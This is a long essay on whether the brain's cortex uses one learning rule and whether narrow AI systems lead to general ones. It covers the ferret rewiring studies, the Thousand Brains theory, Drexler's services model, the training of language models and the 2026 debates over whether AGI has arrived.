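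In 1978 Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex repeats much the same circuit throughout. On this view, the visual cortex handles vision and the auditory cortex handles hearing mainly because one receives signals from the eyes and the other from the ears. The differences between adult areas are consistent with this view, because two copies of one neural network also come to do different things when trained on different data.

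Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer who turned to brain theory, called Mountcastle's article "the Rosetta stone of neuroscience" in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. He took it to mean that every region of the cortex runs a common algorithm. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* objects that Mountcastle claimed only a similar "processing" function. Mountcastle's later summary, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), also makes a weaker claim than Hawkins does. It describes circuits that repeat within each area and share a basic design within any "large entity" of the brain, but may differ between entities in their cells, connections and signal processing.

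The anatomy gives the idea some support. *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power* notes that almost all areas of the cortex have the same six layers, with fairly minor variations. But Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, point out that the standard diagram of the repeated circuit comes from the primary visual cortex, which is an extreme case because its cells are very dense and its layers unusually distinct. Most other areas have less distinct layers, and Beul and Hilgetag doubt that the wiring stays the same when the layers differ so much. Even *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* covers only the sensory cortex, because there is evidence that the frontal cortex computes differently.

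These differences don't settle whether the areas learn differently, since engineers often build networks from layers of different sizes and train them all with one rule. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory* similarly suggests that a cortical layer is thicker where it has more work to do. It acknowledges that the theory has more trouble explaining why the correlations between neurons' activity differ from area to area.

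Byrnes also argues that the human genome is too small to specify the brain's synapses one by one, so genes must rely on general instructions. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold about 6 billion bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, or about 17,000 for every bit. He also notes that evolution made few changes between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with the same brain. These points make a powerful general method of learning plausible, but they don't show that there is only one, since 6 billion bits could describe many different circuits.

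### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

The neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested how much a cortical area depends on its input. In newborn ferrets, they destroyed one of the usual targets of the fibres from the eye and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, a relay on the way to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into this relay, and it passed visual signals to the auditory cortex, which the surgery had not touched.

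Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, showed striped patterns to ferrets after this surgery and found that many cells in the auditory cortex now preferred stripes at a particular angle, like the cells Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats. The ferrets' auditory cells were about as selective as cells in a normal ferret's visual cortex. Cells with the same preference lay close together, so the area had developed a map of angles.

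Visual input changed the rewired auditory cortex a great deal but did not make it a copy of the visual cortex. Its map was less orderly than a normal one. In the visual cortex, regions that prefer different angles meet at points, like the vanes of a pinwheel. Sharma and colleagues counted 4.5 of these points per square millimetre in normal visual cortex and 1.1 in the rewired auditory cortex. The long connections within the rewired area looked partly like those of visual cortex and partly like those of auditory cortex.

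A related experiment tested what the ferrets could do with these signals. The researchers rewired only one hemisphere, then trained the ferrets to go left when the normal side saw a light and right when they heard a sound. Next, they showed a light that only the rewired side could see. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) recounts that the ferrets went left, so they treated the signal as a light even though it arrived in the auditory cortex. They could also tell striped patterns apart, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

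*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes further evidence that the rewired auditory cortex was processing visual input. Destroying the normal visual relay had little effect on how well a ferret detected the light, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex left it mostly unable to do so. It could still detect sounds.

Makin and Krakauer nevertheless doubt that the area had learned a new kind of computation. They suspect that the auditory and visual cortex already perform similar operations on whatever they receive, as Sur's group had suggested. This explanation still supports the idea of a shared method, at least among the areas that first receive signals from the senses, but leaves open whether the method extends to areas that plan or reason. Makin and Krakauer say that nobody knows what would have happened if the visual signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex,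 which has a different structure.

### What happens after blindness and injury

Brain scans show activity in the visual cortex of blind people when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds. In one experiment, blind readers made twice as many errors when researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity at the back of the head. Hawkins and others could take these findings as a natural version of the ferret experiment.

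Makin and Krakauer give several reasons for caution about the claim that other senses take over the visual cortex in blind people. The effects of a magnetic pulse spread beyond where it is applied. Most of the activity is in higher visual areas, some of which respond to touch and sound in sighted people too. These areas tend to keep their original function. For example, one area responds when sighted people see body parts and when blind people recognise them by touch. And when surgeons removed dense cataracts from children who had been blind from birth, some as old as 12, the children could see something immediately, which would be surprising if another sense had taken over their visual cortex.

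An area that keeps its function when its input changes might compute in its own way, or it might use the same learning rule as every other area and get its function from its connections. For example, a region with strong links to the areas that control the hands would probably learn about hands through whichever sense was available. The evidence from blind people doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

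Damage around the time of birth is harder to reconcile with a cortex that can learn anything anywhere. If any area could take over from any other, babies who have strokes should usually recover well, but most have lifelong disabilities. Language sometimes recovers by relying on the right hemisphere, but the areas it uses there already handle some language in healthy people. Sur himself told Reuters that other areas could replace the visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice", according to Bioprocess Online (2000). A believer in a single rule can reasonably answer that an area also needs the right connections, but then an engineer would have to copy the large-scale wiring as well as the rule.

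### Hawkins and the Thousand Brains theory

Hawkins proposed the Thousand Brains theory to explain what the repeated circuit does. According to the theory, each cortical column learns models of whole objects, even though it receives signals from only a small patch of skin or a small part of the eye's view. It learns them by combining what it senses with how the sensor moves, and stores each sensation at a location in a reference frame, a system of coordinates attached to the object.

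Suppose a fingertip touches a smooth, curved surface. It could belong to a mug, a tin can or a bottle, each in many possible positions. The finger moves sideways and meets a handle, which rules out the can and the bottle. The position of the handle relative to the first touch also shows which way the mug is facing. If several fingers touch the mug at once, their columns can compare candidates and keep the ones they share, so the fingers need fewer movements. Hawkins calls this "voting".

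In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested the first program built on the theory, which they named Monty after Mountcastle. Monty has learning modules in place of columns, and they exchange votes in a common format. It moves a small sensor over a household object to identify the object and its orientation. Leadholm and colleagues report that Monty recognised objects in new orientations after little training, coped with noise, detected when an object was symmetrical, and reached an answer sooner when several modules voted.

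Monty can learn a new object without overwriting what it has learned about others, because it stores each new observation only in the model of the object it is examining. When a network learns tasks one after another through backpropagation, it tends to overwrite earlier learning, because each correction can change weights that earlier tasks depend on. Learning without overwriting is an advantage for a machine that has to keep learning, and it is one of the abilities that Zador and colleagues think current AI lacks.

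So far, though, Monty is a specialised system for recognising objects, and starting with a three-dimensional coordinate system is especially helpful for that task. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that roboticists have long used related methods to locate a robot on a map. The theory's claim to generality depends on an extension that they didn't test. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) proposes that reference frames also represent abstract concepts, but it is much less clear what the locations and movements would be when someone learns algebra or company law.

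The biological basis is also uncertain. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* points out that the neocortex has no sharp boundaries between columns. This is a bigger problem for a theory of the brain than for Monty, whose designers weren't trying to reproduce the biology in detail.

### Byrnes's two parts of the brain

Byrnes agrees that the cortex is a fairly uniform learning system, but he emphasizes what directs it more. He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex, the cerebellum and much of the machinery that connects them, and it starts out with almost no knowledge. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits for drives such as hunger and for social instincts. It sends signals that reward some outcomes, punish others and draw attention to things worth learning about. For example, a baby's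 steering part might flag the sound of human speech as important, and the cortex would then learn the language.

This division casts doubt on the premise that developers must work out the hardest functions before they can build a general system. Byrnes thinks the steering part is harder to understand because it contains hundreds of specialised circuits with little in common. The learning part is much larger but more uniform. Developers could therefore build a general learner without understanding most human drives, provided they could design workable reward signals for it. Byrnes considers building the learner first dangerous and would prefer neuroscientists to work out the social instincts before that happens.

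*Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay, argues that the last step to very capable systems could be short. It estimates that going from a brain-like system that seems irrelevant to AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in almost every field, would take zero to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. A small team could do this, especially if training would need only about one gaming graphics card, as the essay claims.

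Byrnes's main reason is the difference between a brain-like learner and a language model. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it becomes useful early, and he expects its progress to slow as it exhausts what people already know. A brain-like learner has to build its understanding through its own experience. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the effort went into reaching the level of a skilled human, and going far beyond it took little more.

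Byrnes also expects developers to find many easy improvements once the basic method works. They could add more artificial neurons, run the system faster or make copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could look for missing details in the roughly 100,000 papers that neuroscientists have written. Until the basic method works, his system might have little commercial use, because language models would already do most things better. He allows for toy demonstrations and niche applications, perhaps in robotics. On his account, narrow systems could therefore come first, but they would be obscure and give little sign of how close a general system was.

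The AlphaZero comparison is weaker than it looks, because chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and a program can play millions of games quickly. Someone who starts a company may wait years to learn whether a decision was good, and can't replay it. Even after a brain-like learner became useful, overcoming this difficulty might take much more research.

Another objection, made in a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, is that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. Another reader answered that computing has only recently become cheap enough for researchers to test candidate algorithms at a realistic scale. That may explain the lack of success so far, but it isn't evidence that anyone will find the algorithm soon.

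A more technical reply to *Foom & Doom 1* questions how quickly extra computing would improve a system that had already matched the best humans. It estimates a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, a system would need about 300 times as much computing to be three standard deviations better than the best human. A well-funded company could supply that in a day if the original ran on one graphics card, but the increase could take years if it needed a data centre. Much of the disagreement about speed therefore depends on Byrnes's low estimate of the computing a brain needs, which nobody can check until a working system exists.

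### What the cortical rule leaves out

Even a complete account of how the cortex learns would not explain the whole brain. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing most of his hippocampus on both sides. Molaison kept his intelligence and could hold a conversation, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. A machine with only a cortical learning rule might have a similar problem.

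The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help select actions and use dopamine signals to learn which actions lead to reward. Temporal-difference learning gives engineers a reasonable substitute. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons and helps with timing and coordination, but people born without one can often still walk and talk, though with difficulty. The cerebellum is probably less essential to a general learner than the hippocampus is.

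Byrnes's own theory includes several of these structures, so it requires a few major discoveries, not just one. If each has the toy model's 70% chance of arriving by the chosen date, four independent discoveries would have a 24% chance of all arriving by then, compared with 3% for ten. The general system would still come later than a product that needed only one discovery, but the expected gap would be much smaller than with ten.

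Zador uses the genome's limited size to argue for a different conclusion from Byrnes's. In *A critique of pure learning*, he proposes that evolution has compressed useful wiring into compact rules, so animals start life with much of what they need. A foal can walk within hours of birth and a spider hatches ready to hunt, too soon for either to have learned these skills from scratch. If the human cortex also depends on much innate structure, its learning rule alone would produce a much slower and less capable learner.

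Byrnes can reply that the foal's early skills come mostly from older parts of the brain, which he already treats as innate. This reply works better for the foal than for the cortex itself. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes how the cortex begins as a layered sheet with common features throughout, and how genes then mark out its regions before activity refines them. Byrnes accepts that the regions need suitable connections to begin with, so the disagreement is about how much information this inherited plan contains and how hard it would be to replace.

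A general learner would also need experience. People take about 20 years to become capable adults, and Byrnes thinks a machine could do the equivalent in a couple of weeks, about 500 times as fast. A program can read or play simulated games at that speed, but a robot can't stack real boxes 500 times faster without breaking them. Many robots could practise in parallel if the system could combine what they learned, though this would cost far more than one graphics card.

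The reward signals could make the first systems narrow even if the learning rule were general. A company that wants a machine to sort parcels will probably reward it for sorting parcels and give it little other experience. Training a machine on broader experience with the same rule might then be much easier than inventing the rule was, which is one way that a period of narrow products could end suddenly.

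### What would distinguish the two accounts

The demonstrations so far are consistent with the brain using either many separate methods or a single one. A team that understands one of many methods should produce a specialised system like Monty, but a team that has found only part of a single method may produce much the same thing. The lack of a general system is some evidence against a simple rule, because Hawkins has been working on one for more than 20 years. It is weaker evidence against a rule that is simple once known but hard to find.

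A better test would be to give Monty's learning module a very different task, such as learning spoken language or planning a journey, without redesigning it. Success would be strong evidence for a common method. If engineers had to invent a new module for each task, the argument from parts would look much stronger. Researchers could also check whether one change to the learning rule improves performance on many unrelated tasks or only on the task it was designed for.

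Neuroscientists could look for evidence of a single learning rule by comparing how synapses change with experience in sensory and frontal areas, using the same measurements in both. They could also try the experiment Makin and Krakauer describe, sending visual signals to the prefrontal cortex of a newborn animal. If that area developed cells that responded most strongly to lines at particular angles, and those cells helped guide behaviour, the shared rule would extend well beyond the senses. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the area might have the right learning rule but the wrong connections.

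Commercial products are less reliable evidence. A growing range of useful ones, each based on a different brain function, would support the argument from parts. But Byrnes expects brain-like systems to have few uses until shortly before they become general, so a long period without such products could mean either that his approach is failing or that it hasn't yet reached the last step.

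## Whether specialised systems lead to general ones

The claim that narrow AI systems arrive before general ones is easy to confuse with the claim that building narrow systems brings researchers closer to a general one. The first can be true even if the second is false. Balloons carried people into the air 120 years before aeroplanes did, but the Wright brothers did not develop their aeroplane by improving a balloon.

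The claim that brain-inspired research may produce narrow systems first is only about timing. Taking each useful brain-inspired product as a sign that general AI is getting closer also assumes that narrow systems are stepping stones to general ones, which philosophers and AI researchers have disputed since the 1960s.

### The first-step fallacy

The "first-step fallacy" is the mistake of treating every improvement in computer programs, however small, as a step towards full AI. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the phrase, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made it well known. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. A monkey that finds a taller tree gets higher, but no tree is tall enough, and nothing the monkey learns about trees will help it build a rocket.

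The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied the argument to modern AI in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She points out that admirers had described Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 each as a step towards something much broader. She argues that when people see a machine do something amazing in one area, they assume the whole field has advanced by the same amount.

Mitchell's evidence is partly historical. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In the 1980s companies invested in expert systems, which applied rules written by human specialists. These systems worked in familiar cases but failed in new ones, because the specialists had relied on common sense that they never wrote down. She thinks neural networks have a related weakness, shortcut learning, in which a network gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example,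 a network trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cows.

This shows that success at one task isn't good evidence of progress towards general AI. A narrow system may still contribute to a general one, depending on what other researchers can reuse.

Researchers could reuse very little of Deep Blue, which relied on chess-specific chips and rules of thumb. AlphaGo was more useful for later work. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a forum post, argues that solving Go gave DeepMind a way to solve a whole class of such games. AlphaGo began by studying human games of Go. AlphaZero needed only the rules, and mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi as well. MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, did not need even the rules, and also learned 57 Atari games. The method had become fairly general, but each trained system was still narrow.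 DeepMind had to train MuZero from scratch for each game, so a copy that had learned chess could not play Pac-Man.

The same review says that GPT-3 might have had 1% of general intelligence and a chess program 0.001%. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3 would be closer to 100% than to the chess program. The numbers are guesses, though, and putting both programs on one scale assumes the continuum that Mitchell denies.

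The transformer is a better counterexample to Dreyfus. Researchers at Google designed it in 2017 for translation and tested it mainly on English to German and English to French. Within a few years, nearly all large language models used it. Work on a narrow task had produced a large step towards general systems. This was hard to see in 2017, when an observer would more likely have named AlphaGo as the most important step.

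The claim that narrow systems are stepping stones to general ones therefore holds for some narrow systems and not for others. A learning rule from the cortex could give other engineers a great deal to build on, even if the first machine to use it only sorted parcels, whereas a copy of the fly's motion detector gives them little.

### Tasks that seemed to need general intelligence

Some researchers thought that certain narrow-looking tasks would require all the abilities of a general intelligence, and called these tasks AI-complete. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems in computer science, where a fast method for solving any one would yield a fast method for thousands of others. Similarly, a machine that could do one AI-complete task could do them all. If such tasks exist, no specialised system can do them.

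Bar-Hillel gave an early example in 1960. A child called John has been looking for his toy box, and the story continues: "The box was in the pen." A French translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing instrument or a playpen. The grammar doesn't help, so the translator has to know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. Bar-Hillel concluded that high-quality translation without human help was out of reach, because nobody could give a machine all the knowledge of this kind it would need.

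Researchers also listed computer vision, language understanding and driving as AI-complete, meaning that they would require general intelligence. Websites relied on this idea when they used CAPTCHAs, puzzles with distorted letters, to keep programs out. But solving CAPTCHAs and sorting photographs turned out not to be AI-complete, because specialised programs learned to do each. One program that solved CAPTCHAs was the brain-inspired vision system that George and colleagues later presented as a step towards common sense. Networks like AlexNet learned to sort photographs without being able to do anything else.

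By 2016, however, specialised neural networks that had learned from pairs of matching sentences could translate well enough for many everyday purposes. Language models now handle Bar-Hillel's sentence easily, using the broad knowledge of boxes and pens that he thought a translator would need. He was roughly right that the hard cases require such knowledge, but wrong that no machine could acquire it.

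When a machine does a supposedly AI-complete task, a narrow method may have been enough, the machine may be broader than the task suggests, or it may have done only an easier version of the task. Driverless taxis, for example, carry passengers in several cities, but only in areas their operators have carefully chosen and mapped. Mitchell similarly argues that tests with names such as "reading comprehension" cover only a small part of the ability they are named after.

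### Many services and no single general agent

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks specialised systems could add up to general intelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the University of Oxford, he proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a system that does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing an engine part. With enough services, people could get any task done without relying on one agent that does everything. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop, says that "comprehensive" in the model's name corresponds to "general" in AGI.

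A fixed collection of services would leave gaps. Suppose it covers 95% of the kinds of task people need done, and a project involves 20 different kinds. If the gaps fall at random, the chance that the collection covers the whole project is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Drexler answers that the services must include one that develops new services.

He also suggests how the system could match a request to the right service. It would describe every task and every service by a long list of numbers, so that similar ones have similar lists. If the task were to label photographs of the surface of Mars, the nearest service might be one that labels desert scenes, which the system could use or retrain. If nothing were close enough, a slower service would train a new system for the task. If that failed, a still slower one would do AI research to find a better design or different training data.

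Drexler's model depends on separating learning from competence. A person learns and works with the same brain, but a developer can train a system in one place and run copies elsewhere that learn nothing more. A system can also have broad knowledge and a narrow role. Knowledge of chemistry, psychology and history might improve a translation service, for example, even if it only translates.

Coordination is a difficulty for the model. If someone asks for help moving a family to Spain, a service has to work out that the move involves visas, schools, removal vans and a tax return, and detect when the plans conflict. A service that can do this for any request already looks fairly general. Drexler can accept this, because he says that well-integrated services would themselves be general AI, and denies only that general AI has to be one agent with its own goals.

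Drexler's forecast about components has proved less accurate. He expected specialised systems to supply specialised services, but a single language model now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. He has since acknowledged this, and also that general agents may be easier to build than he thought. Other parts of his account fit current practice well. Companies adapt one broad model to many limited roles, and language models use search engines and calculators for some tasks. The developers of these products started with a general model and made specialised ones from it, which is the reverse of the order the stepping-stone claim suggests.

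### How language models became broad

A language model's training starts with next-token prediction. A token is a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is:

loss = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If p is 0.25, the loss is 2 bits. If training raises p to 0.5, the loss falls to 1 bit.

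This single objective produces broad abilities because text contains so many tasks. The model needs some geography to predict the word after "The capital of Mongolia is", some arithmetic to predict the end of a worked sum, and a grasp of the plot to predict the name a detective announces on the last page. Nobody has to list these tasks or build a separate system for each.

OpenAI showed the effect with GPT-2 in 2019. It trained the model on about 8 million web pages and never taught it to summarise, but the model would attempt a summary if a user put "TL;DR" after an article. With GPT-3, users could describe a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt. Given examples of two-digit addition, GPT-3 got essentially every new sum right. A version less than a tenth the size, with 13 billion weights, got about half right.

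These results leave open whether the models transfer what they have learned to new tasks or have seen nearly everything before. Google researchers tested this in 2021 with a model called FLAN. They sorted more than 60 language datasets into groups, such as translation and reading comprehension, and rewrote the examples as instructions. They trained the model on all the groups except one and tested it on the remaining one. Without any examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although it was somewhat smaller. Training on some kinds of instruction had improved its performance on other kinds. The web text on which the model was first trained may still have contained similar tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that it could handle something entirely new.

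OpenAI added human judgement with InstructGPT in 2022. Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second network learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model to produce answers that the second network scored highly. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. A small amount of extra training could hardly have taught the smaller model more than GPT-3 knew, so it probably made existing abilities easier to use.

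From 2024, developers also relied heavily on reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning and gets a reward if the final answer is correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that this raised one model's score on a hard American mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so it probably also made the models' abilities more uneven.

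None of these stages involved joining specialised systems together. DeepMind tried something closer to that in 2022 with Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks, including video games and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It learned many of the tasks by imitating recordings of specialised agents. Gato reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 tasks, but its earlier training helped it little with some new ones. Specialised systems can therefore provide training data for a broader one, but training on many tasks doesn't guarantee that learning one will help with another.

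### Sutton's argument from computing power

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, offered an explanation for results like these in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers typically add what they know about a problem, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually someone applies search or learning on a much larger scale and does better.

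Sutton gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples of fields where methods built on human knowledge lost to methods that used more computation. In the 1970s, some speech researchers built knowledge of words and the human vocal tract into their systems, but statistical methods that used more computation did better. He thought researchers kept relying on built-in knowledge because they planned as if computing power were fixed. If the price of computing power halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years, and a method that can't use the extra power will fall behind.

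The argument counts against some brain-inspired research but not all of it. Sutton thought the contents of minds were too complex to build in by hand, and that researchers should build in only the methods that let a system discover them for itself. An engineer who copies a particular circuit is building in knowledge, but one who copies a learning rule might not be, provided the rule keeps improving with more computing. The history of image recognition supports this distinction. Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that the same local patterns matter everywhere in an image. In 2020 Google researchers found that transformers with much less built-in structure did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images, but better after training on 300 million.

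Kriuk thinks that scale produces only broader narrow systems, and points out that a transformer remains a transformer even when a decision tree would suit the problem better. This is true of the model, but it matters less in practice than it sounds, because a model with access to a computer can write and run a decision-tree program.

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Sutton's essay explains the rise of language models fairly well, but in a 2025 interview he argued that they learn from what people have written rather than from their own experience, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

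### How much of the brain is in a language model

The brain-inspired parts of a language model are old and simple. The model has many layers of units with adjustable connections, an idea that goes back to Rosenblatt's perceptron. Reinforcement learning came partly from psychologists' work with animals. Researchers disagree about whether attention was also inspired by the brain.

A standard language model lacks many other features of the brain, including spikes, varied cell types and an equivalent of the hippocampus. Within a single pass, signals go only from lower layers to higher ones. Its weights change by backpropagation and normally stop changing once training ends. Mitchell describes such networks as loosely inspired by the brain but vastly different from it.

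The most human part of a language model is its training text. Developers made these models broadly capable by training them to imitate human writing, without knowing how neurons produce it. Language models are therefore among the most loosely brain-inspired systems. They show that broad systems can be built with little reliance on neuroscience, but they don't refute the prediction that neuromorphic research will produce narrow systems first.

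### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad allows an unusually direct comparison between specialised and broad systems. Each year, top school pupils from around the world attempt six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours each.

In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialised systems on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and it learned partly by the same methods as AlphaZero. AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. Together they solved four of the problems. In 2025 Google DeepMind used a version of its general language model Gemini, and OpenAI used an experimental language model. Each model solved five of that year's six problems.

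| | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) | OpenAI's model (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Score needed for gold | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Form of the problems | Translated into Lean by people | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |
| Time taken | Minutes to three days per problem | Contest time limit | Contest time limit |
| Graders | Two mathematicians, using the contest's rules | Official contest graders | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |

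The broad models did better even though they had less time and no human translator. But the problems change every year, so the seven-point difference does not measure improvement exactly. The Gemini model also had extra training on proofs, and its instructions included hints about how to approach Olympiad problems. When the MathArena project gave the 2025 problems to language models then available to the public, the best scored about 13 points.

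Specialised systems had also improved by then. Harmonic, an American company, reported that its Lean-based system had solved five of the 2025 problems too. The comparison therefore shows that being broad no longer made a system much worse at mathematics, but not that it made a system better. This is still a large change from the time when a champion chess program could only play chess.

The two kinds of system also depended on each other. Google DeepMind used a Gemini model, a broad system, to translate about a million problems into Lean so that AlphaProof, a narrow one, would have enough practice.

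### Where specialised systems keep an advantage

Language models have had much less success in fields where the important data are not text. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, using databases of related sequences and of shapes that biologists have measured. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was about the width of one atom, roughly a third of the next best system's error. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 extended the approach to proteins bound to DNA and other molecules.

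Weather forecasting is similar. Google DeepMind trained GenCast on 40 years of reconstructed global weather, and reported in 2024 that it was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 97% of 1,320 measures. It could produce a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on a single chip. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about storms, but that training doesn't require it to calculate how air pressure will change across the globe.

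These specialised systems may keep their lead because they are cheaper to run as well as more accurate. A forecaster who runs the same calculation several times a day doesn't need a model that can also do unrelated tasks. A broad model doesn't need to replace GenCast or AlphaFold, since it can run them as tools and explain the results. Such a system would be close to what Drexler described, with a language model as the coordinator.

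Specialised systems also use methods from broad ones. AlphaFold 2 uses a form of attention, the mechanism that language models rely on. Methods therefore pass in both directions, so an account in which narrow systems simply accumulate until they become general is incomplete.

### Whether the models of late 2026 are general

In February 2026, four researchers at American universities argued in *Nature* that general AI already exists (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that this is clear "by reasonable standards" once people stop making unfair comparisons with humans.

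According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, Chen and colleagues weigh the evidence in three tiers. The lowest tier is ordinary literacy and conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal Olympiad performance and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the best language models have reached the first two, and that the third is unnecessary because hardly any people reach it. According to Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, their evidence includes a March 2025 test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

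Critics have objected to using behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Tech Policy Press' *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought* traces the practice to functionalism, the view that what makes something intelligent is what it does. It objects that the AI industry builds systems to produce the language that people treat as a sign of thought. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), a letter to *Nature*, similarly argues that behavioural tests may reward pattern matching.

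The philosopher Ned Block had made a more extreme version of this argument in 1981. He imagined a machine that passes a conversation test without any intelligence, by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. No real machine could store such a table, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. A model that handles long conversations must therefore be generalising somehow, though that doesn't show it generalises as people do.

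Much of this dispute is about whether the models have minds (strong AI in Searle's sense), not how broad their abilities are. The more serious doubts about breadth concern tasks the models can't do.

One of these is learning on the job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a model's weights do not change when a user tells it that it did well. Updating them after each conversation could overwrite older knowledge. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, both consider the lack of such learning a major obstacle to general AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that the problem may be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Models can meanwhile keep notes or reread old documents, but this is not equivalent to practising a skill.

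Physical work is another gap. Mitchell cites a paradox named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than one-year-olds at perception and movement. Broad training helps robots somewhat. In 2023 Google DeepMind trained a model on web text and images before teaching it to control a robot arm. The model succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. This shows some transfer from language to movement, but Zador and colleagues still considered making an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen out of reach in 2026.

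Whether AGI must include physical work depends on the definition. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, which excludes physical work and most dealings with other people. After trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, he judged it "almost" AGI. He found that it could carry out an open-ended creative request from a single prompt at about the level of a human expert. But it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and these gaps had become harder to describe because they were no longer simple mistakes.

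Others think this unevenness makes the question less useful. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, said in February 2026 that the idea of a single moment of reaching AGI had become meaningless, as Das reports in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*. He expects systems that are very weak in some ways and already dangerous in others. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing test* describes a proposal in the journal *Science* to judge whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, rather than rank systems on a single scale up to human level.

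Definitions of AGI can also be so modest that they are too easy to meet. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Jensen Huang declared AGI achieved several months before his announcement about GPT-6 Astra. He had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

On the evidence so far, the best models of late 2026 are general across short intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, which is too wide a range to reasonably call narrow. They don't meet the fuller definition of AGI, which includes learning new tasks as people do. A practical test would give a model the same job for six months, with any notes and tools, then compare it with a fresh copy that has the same notes. A person with six months in a job is usually much better at it than a newcomer who has read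 the handover notes.

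## What the order of arrival implies for forecasting

The best models of late 2026 are general by some definitions and not by others, so a forecast date for AGI means little until the forecaster defines the term. Forecasters also have to assume an order of arrival. They have much more reason to count narrow successes if they think general AI will grow out of many of them than if they expect it to come from a single learning method.

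### How the definition changes the date

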